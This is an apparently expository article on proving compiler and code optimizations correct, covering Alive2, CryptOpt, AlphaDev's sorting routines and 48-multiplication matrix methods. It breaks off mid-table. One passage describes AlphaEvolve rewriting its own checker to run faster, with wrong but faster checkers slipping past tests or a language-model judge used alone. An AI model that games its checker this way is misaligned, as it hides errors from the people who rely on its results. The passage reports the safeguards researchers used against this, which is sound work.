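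LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, translates programs into an intermediate language and rewrites them to run faster. Alive2 tries to prove that these rewrites are correct. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021, *Alive2*) ran it on LLVM's own unit tests and reported 47 new bugs, so rewrites by human experts also contain errors that ordinary testing misses. The proof depends on the correctness of Alive2's 23,000 lines of C++, the solver Z3 and the LLVM code that reads the programs.

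Alive2 requires the new code to match the original only where the original has a defined result. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real LLVM issue. The original code shifts the 8-bit number 4 right by x places and keeps the last bit. In binary 4 is 100, so the last bit is 1 only when x = 2, and the code can be replaced by the comparison "x = 2". LLVM leaves the result of shifting an 8-bit number by eight or more places undefined, partly because processors handle it differently. The new code therefore doesn't have to match the original for those values of x.

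The main gap is in checking loops. Alive2 replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, so it misses any error that appears only in later iterations. Some optimized code handles 32 items in one step, and Lopes and colleagues note that checking two such steps takes 64 copies of the original loop. A program that first went wrong at the 65th item would still pass that check. More copies make the formulas larger and the solver slower, so Jelvani, Martin and Nagarakatte, in *Exploring Locally Bounded Translation Validation*, propose a separate bound for each loop.

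The solver can also run out of time. In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that Alive2 confirmed 20 of 30 correct rewrites without loops and timed out on the other ten. Their tool, Trivet, has a language model write a Lean proof that the rewrite is correct while it also looks for a counterexample. Lean checks whichever succeeds first. On 148 rewrites, half of them correct, Trivet proved all 74 correct ones and refuted 73 of the 74 wrong ones. Unlike Alive2's results, some of Trivet's proofs cover numbers of every bit length or, for a restricted class of loops, any number of rounds.

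### Random search with a proved checker

CryptOpt applies equivalence checking to code found by search. Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, in *CryptOpt*, started from Fiat Cryptography, a system that generates code for arithmetic modulo large prime numbers, with a proof that the code is correct. Major web browsers use its output for encrypted connections. CryptOpt turns this code into faster instructions for a particular processor:

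1. It generates a correct sequence of processor instructions, making the free choices at random.
2. It changes one choice, such as the order of two operations or the instruction that performs an addition.
3. It times both versions on the processor itself and keeps the new one unless it is slower.
4. After 200,000 changes, it passes the final version to an equivalence checker.

The checker runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers and gives each distinct value a label. It sorts the parts of a sum into a standard order, so x + y + z and z + x + y get the same label. If the outputs of the two programs have the same labels, the programs are equivalent. Kuepper and colleagues proved the checker correct in the proof assistant Coq, so nobody has to trust the random search. A correct program could still fail the check if the checker's rules were too weak to prove it equivalent. Checking each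 routine took between a fraction of a second and about five minutes.

Across ten AMD and Intel processors, the verified code was on average 1.74 times as fast as code compiled with GCC and 1.40 times as fast as code compiled with Clang, another standard compiler. Multiplication for the curve that Bitcoin uses was 2.62 times as fast as with GCC, but multiplication for P-521, a larger curve, was 3 percent slower.

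The gain was much smaller in complete cryptographic operations. With CryptOpt's routines, the Bitcoin curve's main operation took 527,000 processor cycles, compared with 547,000 for hand-optimized assembly and 530,000 for compiled C code. Kuepper and colleagues also optimized Bitcoin's existing C code directly. The resulting code was on average 1.04 times as fast as the hand-optimized version, but they could not verify the code because Fiat Cryptography had no matching program to compare it with.

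People can also build such proofs in stages. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) describes 19,000 lines of proofs that 15 pairs of cryptographic routines are equivalent. For one routine, each proof covered a single stage of optimization, and together the proofs showed that the final version was correct because the original was. Some of the optimized routines had up to 38 percent higher throughput.

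### A search that sped up its own checker

A correct checker can be too slow for a search that has to score thousands of candidates. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) faced this problem in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, when they used AlphaEvolve to prove that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately.

Such proofs often use gadgets, small fixed structures that translate one problem into another. A classic gadget replaces the condition "x or y or z" with ten shorter conditions and a helper variable w:

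- x; y; z; w
- not x or not y; not y or not z; not x or not z
- x or not w; y or not w; z or not w

If the original condition holds, some choice of w satisfies seven of the ten, but if it fails, no choice satisfies more than six. Trying all 16 combinations of the four variables confirms this. A method that could always satisfy nearly as many short conditions as possible would therefore reveal whether all the original ones can hold together.

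Nagda and colleagues looked for gadgets for MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. Their best gadget has 19 points, which can be divided into four groups in 4¹⁹ (about 275 billion) ways, so they had AlphaEvolve rewrite the checker, rewarding versions that handled the most points in one second on average.

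A wrong checker can easily be faster than a correct one. To guard against this, Nagda and colleagues compared each version's answers with known ones on a varied set of test networks, and had a separate language model judge the code. Each safeguard alone let wrong checkers through, but people who inspected the results found the two together were enough. Brute force was too slow to supply the known answers for large networks, so earlier fast checkers supplied them, and a mistake in one could have passed to the next.

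The final checker took about a second per 19-point gadget and was 10,000 times as fast as brute force, which would therefore take roughly three hours. Brute force is far too slow for a search but acceptable for confirming a single result. Nagda and colleagues checked the final gadgets by brute force, so a mistake in the fast checker could have misdirected the search but not made the theorem false.

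Nagda and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 98.7 percent of the best possible number of links in MAX-4-CUT, down from the previous figure of 98.83 percent. The search had given the gadget's links real-valued weights, which they scaled and rounded to whole numbers between 1 and 1,429. Rounding is less risky here than for a matrix scheme, because it produces another valid gadget with a slightly different score, which brute force can compute exactly.

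### Proofs for code that language models optimize

Language models can now write a faster version of a program and prove that the two are equivalent. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, gave an AI agent 189 small functions written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. For each one, the agent had to find a faster function and prove that it returns the same result on every valid input. It succeeded for 156.

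The median speedup over all 189 functions was 1.12-fold, but a few were much larger. The largest, about 128,000-fold, came from replacing a summing loop with a formula, as n(n + 1)/2 replaces 1 + 2 + … + n. Another function searched for the longest increasing sequence in a list by trying up to 2ⁿ combinations. The agent replaced this search with a table that takes about n² steps to fill, and proved that every entry matches the original search's result.

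Using the old program as the specification means nobody has to write one. It also avoids empty specifications, and *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) points out that verification tools can accept these. But new code that is proved equivalent to the old program will share any mistakes in it.

In Ye and colleagues' second experiment, on 17 real applications, AI agents translated the applications from languages such as C and Rust into Lean, then produced 92 faster functions with proofs. The proofs check each new function against the Lean translation, but only tests check the translation against the original application. Translations of 40 applications passed 87.7 percent of the hidden tests that the originals passed. The optimized applications were on average 1.12 times as fast as the translations, but still nearly seven times slower than the originals.

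Tests accept a lot of wrong code. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 39.5 percent of the GPU routines that one optimization system accepted. They also cite a tool that combined a bounded checker with a language-model judge and had a false-acceptance rate of 33.8 percent. In Xu and colleagues' study, coding agents wrote new optimizations for LLVM. Checking many variants of the test programs with Alive2 exposed errors that the existing test suites rarely caught. Tests can also reject correct code. Some LLVM tests compare the text of the output, so they fail a program that computes b + a instead of a + b.

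A missing proof is weaker evidence of an error than a counterexample. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that generated programs' success on tests approached 100 percent while success on proofs rose much more slowly, but some of the unproved programs may be correct. A proof attempt can fail because of a flaw in the proof. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models' proofs were correct in 56.4 percent of 1,000 attempts, and in 79.7 percent once the models could revise them using the checker's error messages.

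An equivalence proof does not show that the new code is faster. In *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026), every rewrite by a language model passed the equivalence checker Alive2, but on average the resulting programs took nearly twice as long to run as those optimized by Wyvern, an existing tool.

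## Searching for the shortest program

Equivalence checkers make it safe to replace one piece of code with another, so a computer can search for the replacement. Superoptimization is the search for the most efficient sequence of machine instructions, usually the shortest, that does the same job as a given one. The best-known recent example is AlphaDev, a system Google DeepMind presented in June 2023 with new routines for sorting three to five items. Its developers also claimed that no shorter routine exists for three items, which is true only under restrictions they did not state alongside the claim.

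### Enumerating programs by length

Alexia Massalin coined the term superoptimization in 1987. Massalin's program generated every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, and ran each on a few test inputs. Nearly all failed immediately, and Massalin inspected the rest by hand, a step that later tools replaced with equivalence proofs. Because the program searched in order of length, the first sequence that worked was also the shortest.

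The most famous result from Massalin's program is a way to compute the sign of a number x, which is −1, 0 or 1. A programmer would normally write two tests and jump to a different instruction depending on the results. The program found a sequence of four Motorola 68000 processor instructions that needs no jumps. The instructions use the carry flag, a bit that records whether the last addition or subtraction carried or borrowed past the number's highest bit. They build up the answer in a second register, y (a register is one of the few storage slots inside the processor).

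1. Add x to itself. Negative numbers have a 1 as their top bit, which drops out, so the carry is 1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise.
2. Subtract y from itself, and then subtract the carry. This makes y equal to −1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise, and leaves the carry as it was.
3. Subtract the doubled x and the carry from zero. The carry is now 0 if x is zero and 1 otherwise.
4. Add y to itself, and then add the carry. This gives −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative number, 0 + 0 = 0 for zero and 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive number.

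Compilers can store such shorter sequences and use them wherever the longer version appears. According to an answer on Computer Science Stack Exchange (2023), the GCC compiler relied for many years on sequences found by the tool GNU superopt.

The method quickly becomes too slow as programs get longer. Suppose a routine sorts three items in registers, with one spare register, using four kinds of instruction that each take two registers. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 choices at each step, which gives about 7 × 10¹⁹ programs of 11 instructions. For five items and 33 instructions, there are about 10⁷¹ programs.

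### When a finished search is a lower bound

If a search covers every program of 10 instructions and none of them works, then every working program has at least 11. A completed exhaustive search therefore proves a lower bound for the model of computation defined by the instructions and registers the search allowed.

The shortest program for sorting two items can be checked by hand. Suppose a program may copy one register to another, compare two registers, and copy only if the last comparison gave a chosen result, "less" or "greater". Four instructions are enough: copy the second item to a spare register, compare the two items, and, if the first is larger, copy it over the second and copy the spare over the first. None of the 46,656 three-instruction programs works. One instruction has to be the comparison. If the items are in the wrong order, the other two instructions have to change both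 registers, and the first change overwrites a number that has no copy.

The bound of four does not apply if the processor has instructions for the minimum and maximum of two numbers, as many do. A program can then sort the two items in three instructions. It copies the first item to the spare register, replaces the first with the minimum of the two, and replaces the second with the maximum of itself and the copy.

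Searches also skip programs to save time. A pruning rule is harmless if it always leaves at least one shortest program to find, and its user has to prove that it does. Without that proof, the search can still find good programs, but its failure to find a shorter one doesn't prove that none exists.

### AlphaDev's game

In AlphaDev's game, each move appends one instruction to the program. The player sees the program so far and the contents of registers and memory after it has run on a set of test inputs (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*). It is rewarded for correct outputs and for a short program or a short measured running time. A neural network, trained on earlier games, guides a search through possible next moves. Training took up to two days on as many as 16 cores of Google's machine-learning chips, while up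 to 512 other processes played games.

The baseline programs for sorting a fixed number of items were sorting networks, which make the same compare-and-swap steps whatever the data. Each step takes four instructions, as in the two-item example, and each item needs one instruction to load it from memory and one to store it. A network for three items has three steps, so it takes 3 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 18 instructions.

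| Routine | AlphaDev | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 items | 17 | 18 |
| Exactly 4 items | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 items | 42 | 46 |
| Up to 3 items | 21 | 33 |
| Up to 4 items | 37 | 66 |
| Up to 5 items | 63 | 115 |

The large savings in the lower half come mostly from sharing code. The human benchmark checks how many items there are, then jumps to a separate network for that number. The networks for two, three, four and five items account for 100 of its 115 instructions. AlphaDev's routine for up to four items sorts the first three, stops if there are no more, and otherwise inserts the fourth.

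For exactly three items, a, b and c, the saving is a single copy instruction. The network first orders b and c, so that b is at most c. It then compares a with c, puts the larger in third place and keeps the smaller, s. Finally, it compares s with b to fill the first two places. The usual code begins this last step by copying s into first place, then overwrites it with b if b is smaller. AlphaDev omits the copy, which leaves a in first place. If s is smaller than b, it is also smaller than c, so s must be a, which is already in first place. Otherwise, b is the smallest and moves into first place.

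AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items still makes three comparisons, the minimum by the counting argument. AlphaDev improved a record for instruction count but did not beat a proved limit on sorting.

### "No program shorter than 17"

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that a brute-force search had enumerated roughly 10³² programs in more than three days and proved that "no program shorter than 17 instructions exists for sort3". Running that many programs in three days would mean about 4 × 10²⁶ a second, so 10³² must be the size of the search space, and pruning rules must have eliminated almost all of it.

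Within two months, Neri (2023) published routines with 14 and 15 instructions in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. The 14-instruction routine contains a loop. It orders the first two items and finishes if the third is at least as large as both. Otherwise, it swaps the third with the larger of the two and jumps back to the start. The processor executes 10 instructions when the third item is the largest and 20 otherwise, so a shorter program can take more steps to run.

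The 15-instruction routine has no jumps, which rules out the reading that Mankowitz and colleagues meant only programs without jumps. It makes all three comparisons and combines the results into a number from 0 to 7, using instructions that add or subtract the carry flag. That number selects entries in a table of 24 small values that give each item's storage position. The table is in memory and does not count towards the 15 instructions.

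Neri later noted in a correction on the project page that the 15-instruction routine works only if none of the numbers is negative. The carry flag reflects an unsigned comparison, in which −1 counts as the largest 32-bit number. The routine therefore solves a slightly easier problem than the 14-instruction one, which also handles negative numbers.

Neri's routines use jumps, arithmetic on the carry flag and table lookups, and the 14-instruction one also compares a register directly with a number in memory. AlphaDev's sorting routines for a fixed number of items only copy, compare and copy conditionally. Mankowitz and colleagues say in their paper that they used a subset of the processor's instructions, but not in the sentence about 17 instructions. Their list of pruning rules also leaves unclear exactly what the brute-force search covered. One rule allows only one read from each memory location,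 but the 17-instruction routine in the paper's supplement reads the third item twice.

The number of instructions needed also depends on the processor. On x86 processors, which AlphaDev targeted, most instructions overwrite one of their inputs, so programs need extra copies. Arm processors can write a result to a third register. *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (Justine, 2023) gives an Arm routine for three items that has 13 instructions and doesn't need the copy that AlphaDev removed.

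### A second exhaustive search

Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, repeated the search with the restrictions spelled out: copies, comparisons and conditional copies between registers, with one spare register. They start with the items already in registers, so their counts leave out loads and stores. Their program runs each partial routine on all orderings of the items at the same time, and three of its pruning rules cannot lose every shortest routine:

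- Drop a partial routine if some ordering has lost one of its numbers from every register, because nothing can bring it back.
- Work out in advance the fewest instructions that would sort each ordering alone. Drop a partial routine if any ordering needs more than the remaining budget.
- If two partial routines leave the same register contents for every ordering, keep only one, because any continuation works equally well for both.

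With these rules, the shortest routine for three items has 11 instructions. Adding three loads and three stores gives 17, which confirms DeepMind's number in this model. An independent search with a constraint solver found the same 5,602 shortest routines. For four items, a two-week search found no routine of 19 instructions. The standard network has 20, so it is optimal in this model and AlphaDev could not have shortened it.

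The result for four items covers only routines with one spare register. The 28-instruction routine in the AlphaDev supplement uses six registers, two of them spare, so Ullrich and Hack's search doesn't show that 28 is the minimum there. For five items, Ullrich and Hack list a length of about 33, without a proof. AlphaDev's 42 instructions for five items include at least ten loads and stores, which leaves at most 32 others. AlphaDev can also reread an item from memory when it needs another copy, so its game allows routines that Ullrich and Hack's model excludes.

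Ullrich and Hack also tried other kinds of search on the same task. A solver-based search uses a solver to find a routine that works on a few inputs, then to find an input on which that routine fails. It adds that input to the list and repeats. Random search, as in the 2013 program STOKE, changes an existing program at random. It scores the result by its errors on tests and its estimated running time, and sometimes accepts a worse version to avoid getting stuck.

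| Method | Time for 3 items | Time for 4 items |
|---|---|---|
| Ullrich and Hack's enumeration, fastest setting | 0.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Constraint solver (Chuffed) | 0.9 seconds | None found |
| Planning software (Lama) | 3.5 seconds | None found |
| Logic solver (Z3) with counterexamples | 25 minutes | None found |
| STOKE | None found | Not tried |
| AlphaDev, as DeepMind reported | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |

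For five items, the enumeration took 11 minutes and AlphaDev took about 1,050 minutes. Ullrich and Hack ran the enumeration on what they call a standard notebook, although the processor they name is a desktop model. AlphaDev ran on a cluster of machine-learning chips.

The fastest setting adds a rule that can discard some of the shortest routines. It drops a partial routine if it leaves the items in more distinct orders than the best partial routine one instruction shorter does. For three items, the rule keeps only 222 of the 5,602 solutions. The 2.4 seconds for four items is therefore only the time to find a 20-instruction routine. Proving that no 19-instruction routine exists took two weeks. AlphaDev's times are also for finding routines, not for proving them optimal.

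In DeepMind's own tests, a version of random search adapted to sorting failed to find the shortest routines from scratch. But when it started from a sorting network, it found routines as short as AlphaDev's for three, four and five items, with less computation. Reinforcement learning had a clearer advantage on routines for a variable number of items. AlphaDev found faster ones after examining at most 12 million programs, compared with up to 31 trillion for random search.

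### Ties

Three 32-bit numbers have 2⁹⁶ possible combinations of values, too many to test. But the behavior of a routine that only compares and moves numbers depends only on their order, including ties. Three numbers have 13 possible orders: six without ties, three with the two smaller numbers equal, three with the two larger equal, and one with all three equal. A routine of this kind that passes all 13 tests is correct for every input. Mankowitz and colleagues tested candidates on all 13 orders for three numbers, 75 for four and 541 for five.

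The code in the paper's main figure fails on one of the 13. According to a comment on Computer Science Stack Exchange, it turns 2, 1, 1 into 2, 1, 2. The missing copy causes the error. In the last step, s and b are both 1, but the code moves b into first place only if s is greater than b, so the 2 stays there and one of the 1s is lost. The condition should be "greater than or equal to". The complete 17-instruction routine in the supplement uses a different final comparison and correctly returns 1, 1, 2, so the mistake is in the figure, not in the routine that the search found.

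The figure has also caused confusion because it shows only the last two of the three comparisons. Justine ran it as a complete program, and it turned 3, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 3.

Ullrich and Hack test only orders of different numbers and state that a routine that sorts all of them is correct for every input, but the same tie shows that this is wrong. Putting the missing first comparison in front of the figure's code gives an 11-instruction routine in their instruction set that sorts all six orders of three different numbers but fails on 2, 1, 1. Some of their 5,602 routines are therefore wrong on ties, so anyone who wants to use one should test it on the seven orders with ties. Their lower bounds are unaffected, because a routine that handles every input must also handle inputs without ties.

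For larger numbers of items, the zero-one principle reduces the number of tests needed. This theorem says that a sorting network is correct if it sorts every list of 0s and 1s, which for eight items means 256 lists instead of 545,835 orders. It holds for any code built only from minimums and maximums. The sorting library djbsort (2026) includes tools that rewrite a compiled program's instructions as minimums and maximums, then use the principle to verify the program.

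The 0-1 principle does not hold in general for programs with conditional copies. The AlphaDev supplement contains a 26-instruction routine that sorts every list of four 0s and 1s, but turns 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 3, 4. One step compares the 2 with the 3 and moves the smallest number into place only if the 2 is at least as large as the 3. In a list of 0s and 1s, the two compared numbers can both be 1, and then the move happens. Mankowitz and colleagues proved a version of the principle for programs whose conditional copies satisfy an extra condition, and used it to search for routines for six, seven and eight items. These were shorter than the human benchmarks by three, two and one instructions, respectively.

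### Why shorter code may not be faster

A modern processor works on several instructions at once, so the running time depends largely on the longest chain of instructions in which each needs the result of the one before. Copying one register to another barely adds to the running time, because the processor can relabel the register instead. zeux (2023) timed the last two comparisons of the three-item network on an AMD processor and measured the same number of cycles with and without the copy that AlphaDev removed. The copy still takes up memory and some of the processor's capacity to read instructions, so removing it may help elsewhere.

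Routines of equal length can also differ widely in speed. In Ullrich and Hack's test on short random lists, the fastest 11-instruction routine for three items took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest took 10.9. AlphaDev's took 6.7, and their ordinary handwritten C++ version took 6.6. Their eight-instruction routines that used minimum and maximum instructions took 4.6 milliseconds. Neri's plain C++ routine compiled to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, but AlphaDev's took 6 to 29 percent longer, depending on the processor and compiler.

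Mankowitz and colleagues measured how well length predicts speed. For routines without jumps, the correlation was at least 0.98, but the programs compared differed in length by several instructions of various kinds, so this doesn't show that removing one copy instruction saves time. For routines that contain jumps and handle up to three, four and five items, the correlation was 0.65, −0.02 and −0.68 respectively, so longer programs for up to five items tended to be faster. A processor predicts which way a jump will go and starts on the instructions there, and a wrong prediction wastes far more time than a few extra instructions take.

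AlphaDev therefore optimized the routines with jumps for measured time. These routines took 4 to 6 percent less time than the human benchmarks, a much smaller reduction than in length. In a separate test on a programming-contest problem, its fastest program had 29 instructions to the human program's 13 but took about 12 percent less time because it replaced multiplications with additions and subtractions.

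### What went into the standard library

The AlphaDev routines reached users through LLVM's C++ standard library. The patch, Gelmi's *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (2022), dates from January 2022. Klauser (2022) committed it in April, more than a year before AlphaDev was announced. In *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) report speed gains of up to 70 percent for short sequences and about 1.7 percent for sequences of more than 250,000 items.

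DeepMind's engineers translated AlphaDev's machine instructions into C++ for the library, and each user's compiler translates the C++ back into instructions, possibly different ones. For five items, the engineers chose a 43-instruction version over the 42-instruction one because it led to more efficient C++. A Hacker News commenter who reported having reviewed the work warned that a compiler may treat the three-item function differently when recompiling it, so a saving in the original instructions may be lost. The library version does handle ties correctly. Its last step keeps the first item in place only if s is strictly smaller than b, so it sorts 2, 1, 1 into 1, 1, 2.

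Most of the 70 percent speedup probably came from replacing the old library code's jumps with conditional copies, which makes the code branchless, rather than from new sequences of instructions. Another commenter in the same discussion gave this explanation, and DeepMind's measurements support it. In LLVM's source code, the new four-item routine is the standard network of five compare-and-swap steps, without any AlphaDev shortcut. Yet on all three processors and for all three types of number that DeepMind tested, the speedup was larger for four items than for three, where the library does use the shortcut. For 32-bit integers, the time for four items fell by 58 to 70 percent. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the branchless code and the shortcut.

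For long lists, the effect is small because the short routines do only a small part of the work. At 262,144 items, DeepMind's results ranged from 2.8 percent faster, for 64-bit integers on an AMD processor, to 1.2 percent slower, for floating-point numbers on an Intel one. The announced 1.7 percent matches the result for 32-bit integers on an Arm processor. In *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025), adding the routines for three to five items to quicksort made a negligible difference on random lists of any size. Also adding the routines for six to eight items made quicksort about 1.25 times as fast at 10,000 items, with a smaller gain at larger sizes. Justine's own sorting function processed 255 megabytes a second with the short routines and 275 without them.

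The new code only sorts plain numbers into their usual ascending or descending order. Other data, such as text, still goes through the old routines. In 2024 Klauser simplified the library's sorting code. The library's developers reverted the change because it seemed to slow down sorting of small inputs, but restored it in October because, Klauser (2024) explained, it also fixed an earlier slowdown. The three-item shortcut was still in LLVM in January 2025.

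### Language models as superoptimizers

Language models can work on much longer programs than exhaustive search can. In 2025 Anjiang Wei and colleagues published a collection of 8,072 programs that GCC had compiled into machine instructions at its standard high optimization setting. They trained a model with seven billion parameters to rewrite the instructions, rewarding rewrites that passed tests and ran faster than GCC's version. The model's rewrites passed the tests for about 95 percent of programs and were on average nearly 1.5 times as fast as GCC's.

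Passing the tests does not prove these rewrites correct, and the shortcut of testing 13 orders works only for code that does nothing but compare and move its items. The agents in Ye and colleagues' study supplied proofs, but only for small functions, and the typical speedup was smaller.

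## What the operation count leaves out

Published methods for multiplying two 4×4 matrices use 64, 49, 48, 47 or 46 multiplications. All the counts are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about the matrix entries and how people will use the method. None accounts for additions, the time to move numbers through memory, or rounding errors.

### The counts and their assumptions

A month after AlphaEvolve found its method, which uses complex numbers, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) gave a version that does not need them.

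| Multiplications | Year | Found by | Works for | Works on blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | | School method | Any numbers | Yes |
| 48 | 1968 | Winograd | Numbers with xy = yx | No |
| 49 | 1969 | Strassen | Any numbers | Yes |
| 46 | 1970 | Waksman | Numbers with xy = yx that one can halve | No |
| 46 | 2019 | Rosowski | Numbers with xy = yx | No |
| 47 | 2022 | AlphaTensor | Arithmetic modulo 2 | Yes |
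| 48 | 2024 | Kaporin | Complex numbers | Yes |
| 48 | 2025 | AlphaEvolve | Complex numbers | Yes |
| 48 | 2025 | Dumas and colleagues | Any numbers that one can halve | Yes |

The 47-multiplication method depends on 1 + 1 being 0 in arithmetic modulo 2. An unwanted term that appears twice vanishes there, but with ordinary numbers it would stay in the answer with coefficient 2. The method of Dumas and colleagues does not work modulo 2 because it uses the coefficient ½, which does not exist there, since 2 is the same as 0 and no number times 0 gives 1.

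Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers by changing coordinates. For any invertible matrices U, V and W, the product AB equals U⁻¹(UAV⁻¹)(VBW⁻¹)W, so one can apply a method to UAV⁻¹ and VBW⁻¹ and then convert the result back. This changes the coefficients but not the number of multiplications, because the count excludes multiplication by fixed constants. AlphaEvolve's method is highly symmetric, and its 48 products fall into a family of 16 and a family of 32. To make every coefficient rational, they only had to find coordinates that worked for one product from each family and for four of the symmetries.

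The same trick does not work on the method Igor Kaporin published in 2024, before AlphaEvolve. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) proved in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* that no change of coordinates makes Kaporin's coefficients real, and that none turns AlphaEvolve's into whole numbers.

### Why 46 does not beat 48

In 1968, a year before Strassen's paper, Winograd used the identity

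(a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) = a₁b₁ + b₂a₂ + a₁a₂ + b₂b₁.

For ordinary numbers b₂a₂ = a₂b₂, so the single multiplication (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) gives a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ plus two unwanted products, a₁a₂ and b₂b₁. The first depends only on the row of A and the second only on the column of B, so each can be computed once and reused across that row or column of the answer. A 4×4 product therefore takes two multiplications for each of its 16 entries, plus eight for the rows of A and eight for the columns of B, for a total of 48.

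Abraham Waksman reduced the number of multiplications for 4×4 matrices with commuting entries to 46 in 1970, using a method that divides by 2. Rosowski's *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) removed the division. *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) describes a computer search over all sizes up to 7×7 that found nothing better than Rosowski's counts.

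These methods fail on blocks. If the four letters in Winograd's identity stand for 1,000×1,000 matrices, b₂a₂ and a₂b₂ are usually different, and the identity gives a₁b₁ + b₂a₂ instead of a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. Winograd's method still works directly on n×n matrices of numbers, but it takes n³/2 + n² multiplications, so the exponent stays at 3. A 46-multiplication method that worked on blocks would have an exponent of about 2.762 and would have beaten Strassen's method a year after he published it. Converting Waksman's method into one that works on blocks can double the count to 92, which is more than the school method's 64.

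The 46 and the 48 are thus records for different tasks. The 46 applies when the entries are plain numbers, and the 48 applies when the method has to work on blocks, as recursion requires.

### What DeepMind wrote and what people read

Lance Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *Alpha Tensor* (2022) that AlphaTensor's 4×4 result held only modulo 2 and that much of the press had missed this. AlphaTensor did set records for ordinary numbers with other matrix shapes, such as a 3×4 matrix times a 4×5 matrix. Fortnow also noted that the 4×4 method, which uses 47 multiplications, gives an exponent of about 2.78, far above the best exponent then known, 2.37.

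Shortly after the announcement, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer lowered AlphaTensor's record for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 96 multiplications to 95. A method for 5×5 matrices must use 91 or fewer multiplications to have a better exponent than Strassen's, so neither record gave a faster way to multiply very large matrices.

In 2025 Novikov and colleagues announced that AlphaEvolve could multiply complex-valued 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, and that Strassen's method had been "previously known as the best in this setting". Their announcement did not mention the non-commutative condition. Complex numbers commute, so without that condition the claim about Strassen's method is wrong. Winograd's method already used 48 multiplications in 1968, and Waksman's used 46. The introduction to their paper was more precise and referred to a "rank less than 49". The technical term "rank" includes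 the condition, but few readers outside the field would know that.

According to the announcement, AlphaEvolve also made a matrix multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut training time by 1 percent. That speedup came from a better way of dividing large matrices into pieces, not from the 48-multiplication method.

Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University who disclaims expertise in matrix algorithms, doubted in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that the 4×4 result had practical value or much theoretical interest. Davis noted that multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, since ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d) give both parts of (a + bi)(c + di) after additions and subtractions. For real matrices, AlphaEvolve's method would therefore take between 50 real multiplications, if only one of its 48 products is complex,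 and 144, if all are. Davis also criticized the press coverage, particularly a Nature headline that called AlphaEvolve a "general-purpose science AI", because the system only works on problems whose solutions a program can score.

Davis's objection to complex numbers was correct when it appeared on 2 June 2025. If all 48 products are complex, applying the method recursively triples the number of real multiplications, so it would use fewer than Strassen's method only for matrices with more than about 10³² rows. The rational version appeared later that month and removed this problem, but the additions still take time.

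### Counting the additions

Following the coefficients of the rational method literally takes 1,216 additions and multiplications by constants. Many of the sums share parts, and Dumas and colleagues reduced the number to 315 by computing shared parts once and reusing them. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) then gives a version with 204, of which 200 are additions or subtractions and four are halvings.

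The new method therefore takes 252 operations for one 4×4 product. Two rounds of Strassen's method, in the known form with the fewest operations, take 49 multiplications and 156 additions, or 205 operations. The school method takes 64 multiplications and 48 additions, or 112 operations. If a multiplication takes as long as ten additions, the new method is slightly faster than the school method. It is faster than Strassen's only if a multiplication takes longer than 48 additions, since it uses one fewer multiplication but 48 more of the other operations.

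No ordinary processor has such a high ratio of multiplication time to addition time for single numbers. The ratio is high for b×b blocks, because multiplying two of them by the schoolbook method takes 2b³ − b² operations and adding them takes only b². The new method therefore has to be judged on large matrices.

When the method is applied recursively, the first level needs 204 additions of blocks with n/4 rows. Each further level has 48 times as many block additions, on blocks with a sixteenth as many entries, so it takes three times as many operations as the level before. Over all levels, the additions come to 204/(48 − 16) = 6.375 operations for every multiplication, apart from a term that grows only as n². The total is close to 7.375 × n^2.7925 operations, and 7.375 is called the leading constant. Multiplications, the only operations in the headline count, make up less than 14 percent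 of the total.

The corresponding constant for Strassen's method is 6, if one uses a form due to Winograd with 15 additions instead of 18. For matrices with 1,024 rows the totals are:

| Method | Multiplications | All operations |
|---|---|---|
| School | 1.07 billion | 2.15 billion |
| Strassen, in Winograd's form | 282 million | 1.69 billion |
| 48-multiplication method, 204 other operations | 255 million | 1.87 billion |

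The 48-multiplication method uses the fewest multiplications, but Strassen's method uses the fewest operations.

### Crossover sizes

The method with the smaller exponent takes fewer steps once n is large enough. If one method takes c₁ × n^2.7925 steps and the other takes c₂ × n^2.8074, they take the same number when n^0.0149 = c₁/c₂, which happens when n is c₁/c₂ raised to a power of about 67. Small changes in the constants therefore have a huge effect on this crossover size. Dividing c₁ by 1.1 makes it about 600 times smaller.

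| Version of the 48-multiplication method | Its constant | Strassen's constant | Crossover size, in rows |
|---|---|---|---|
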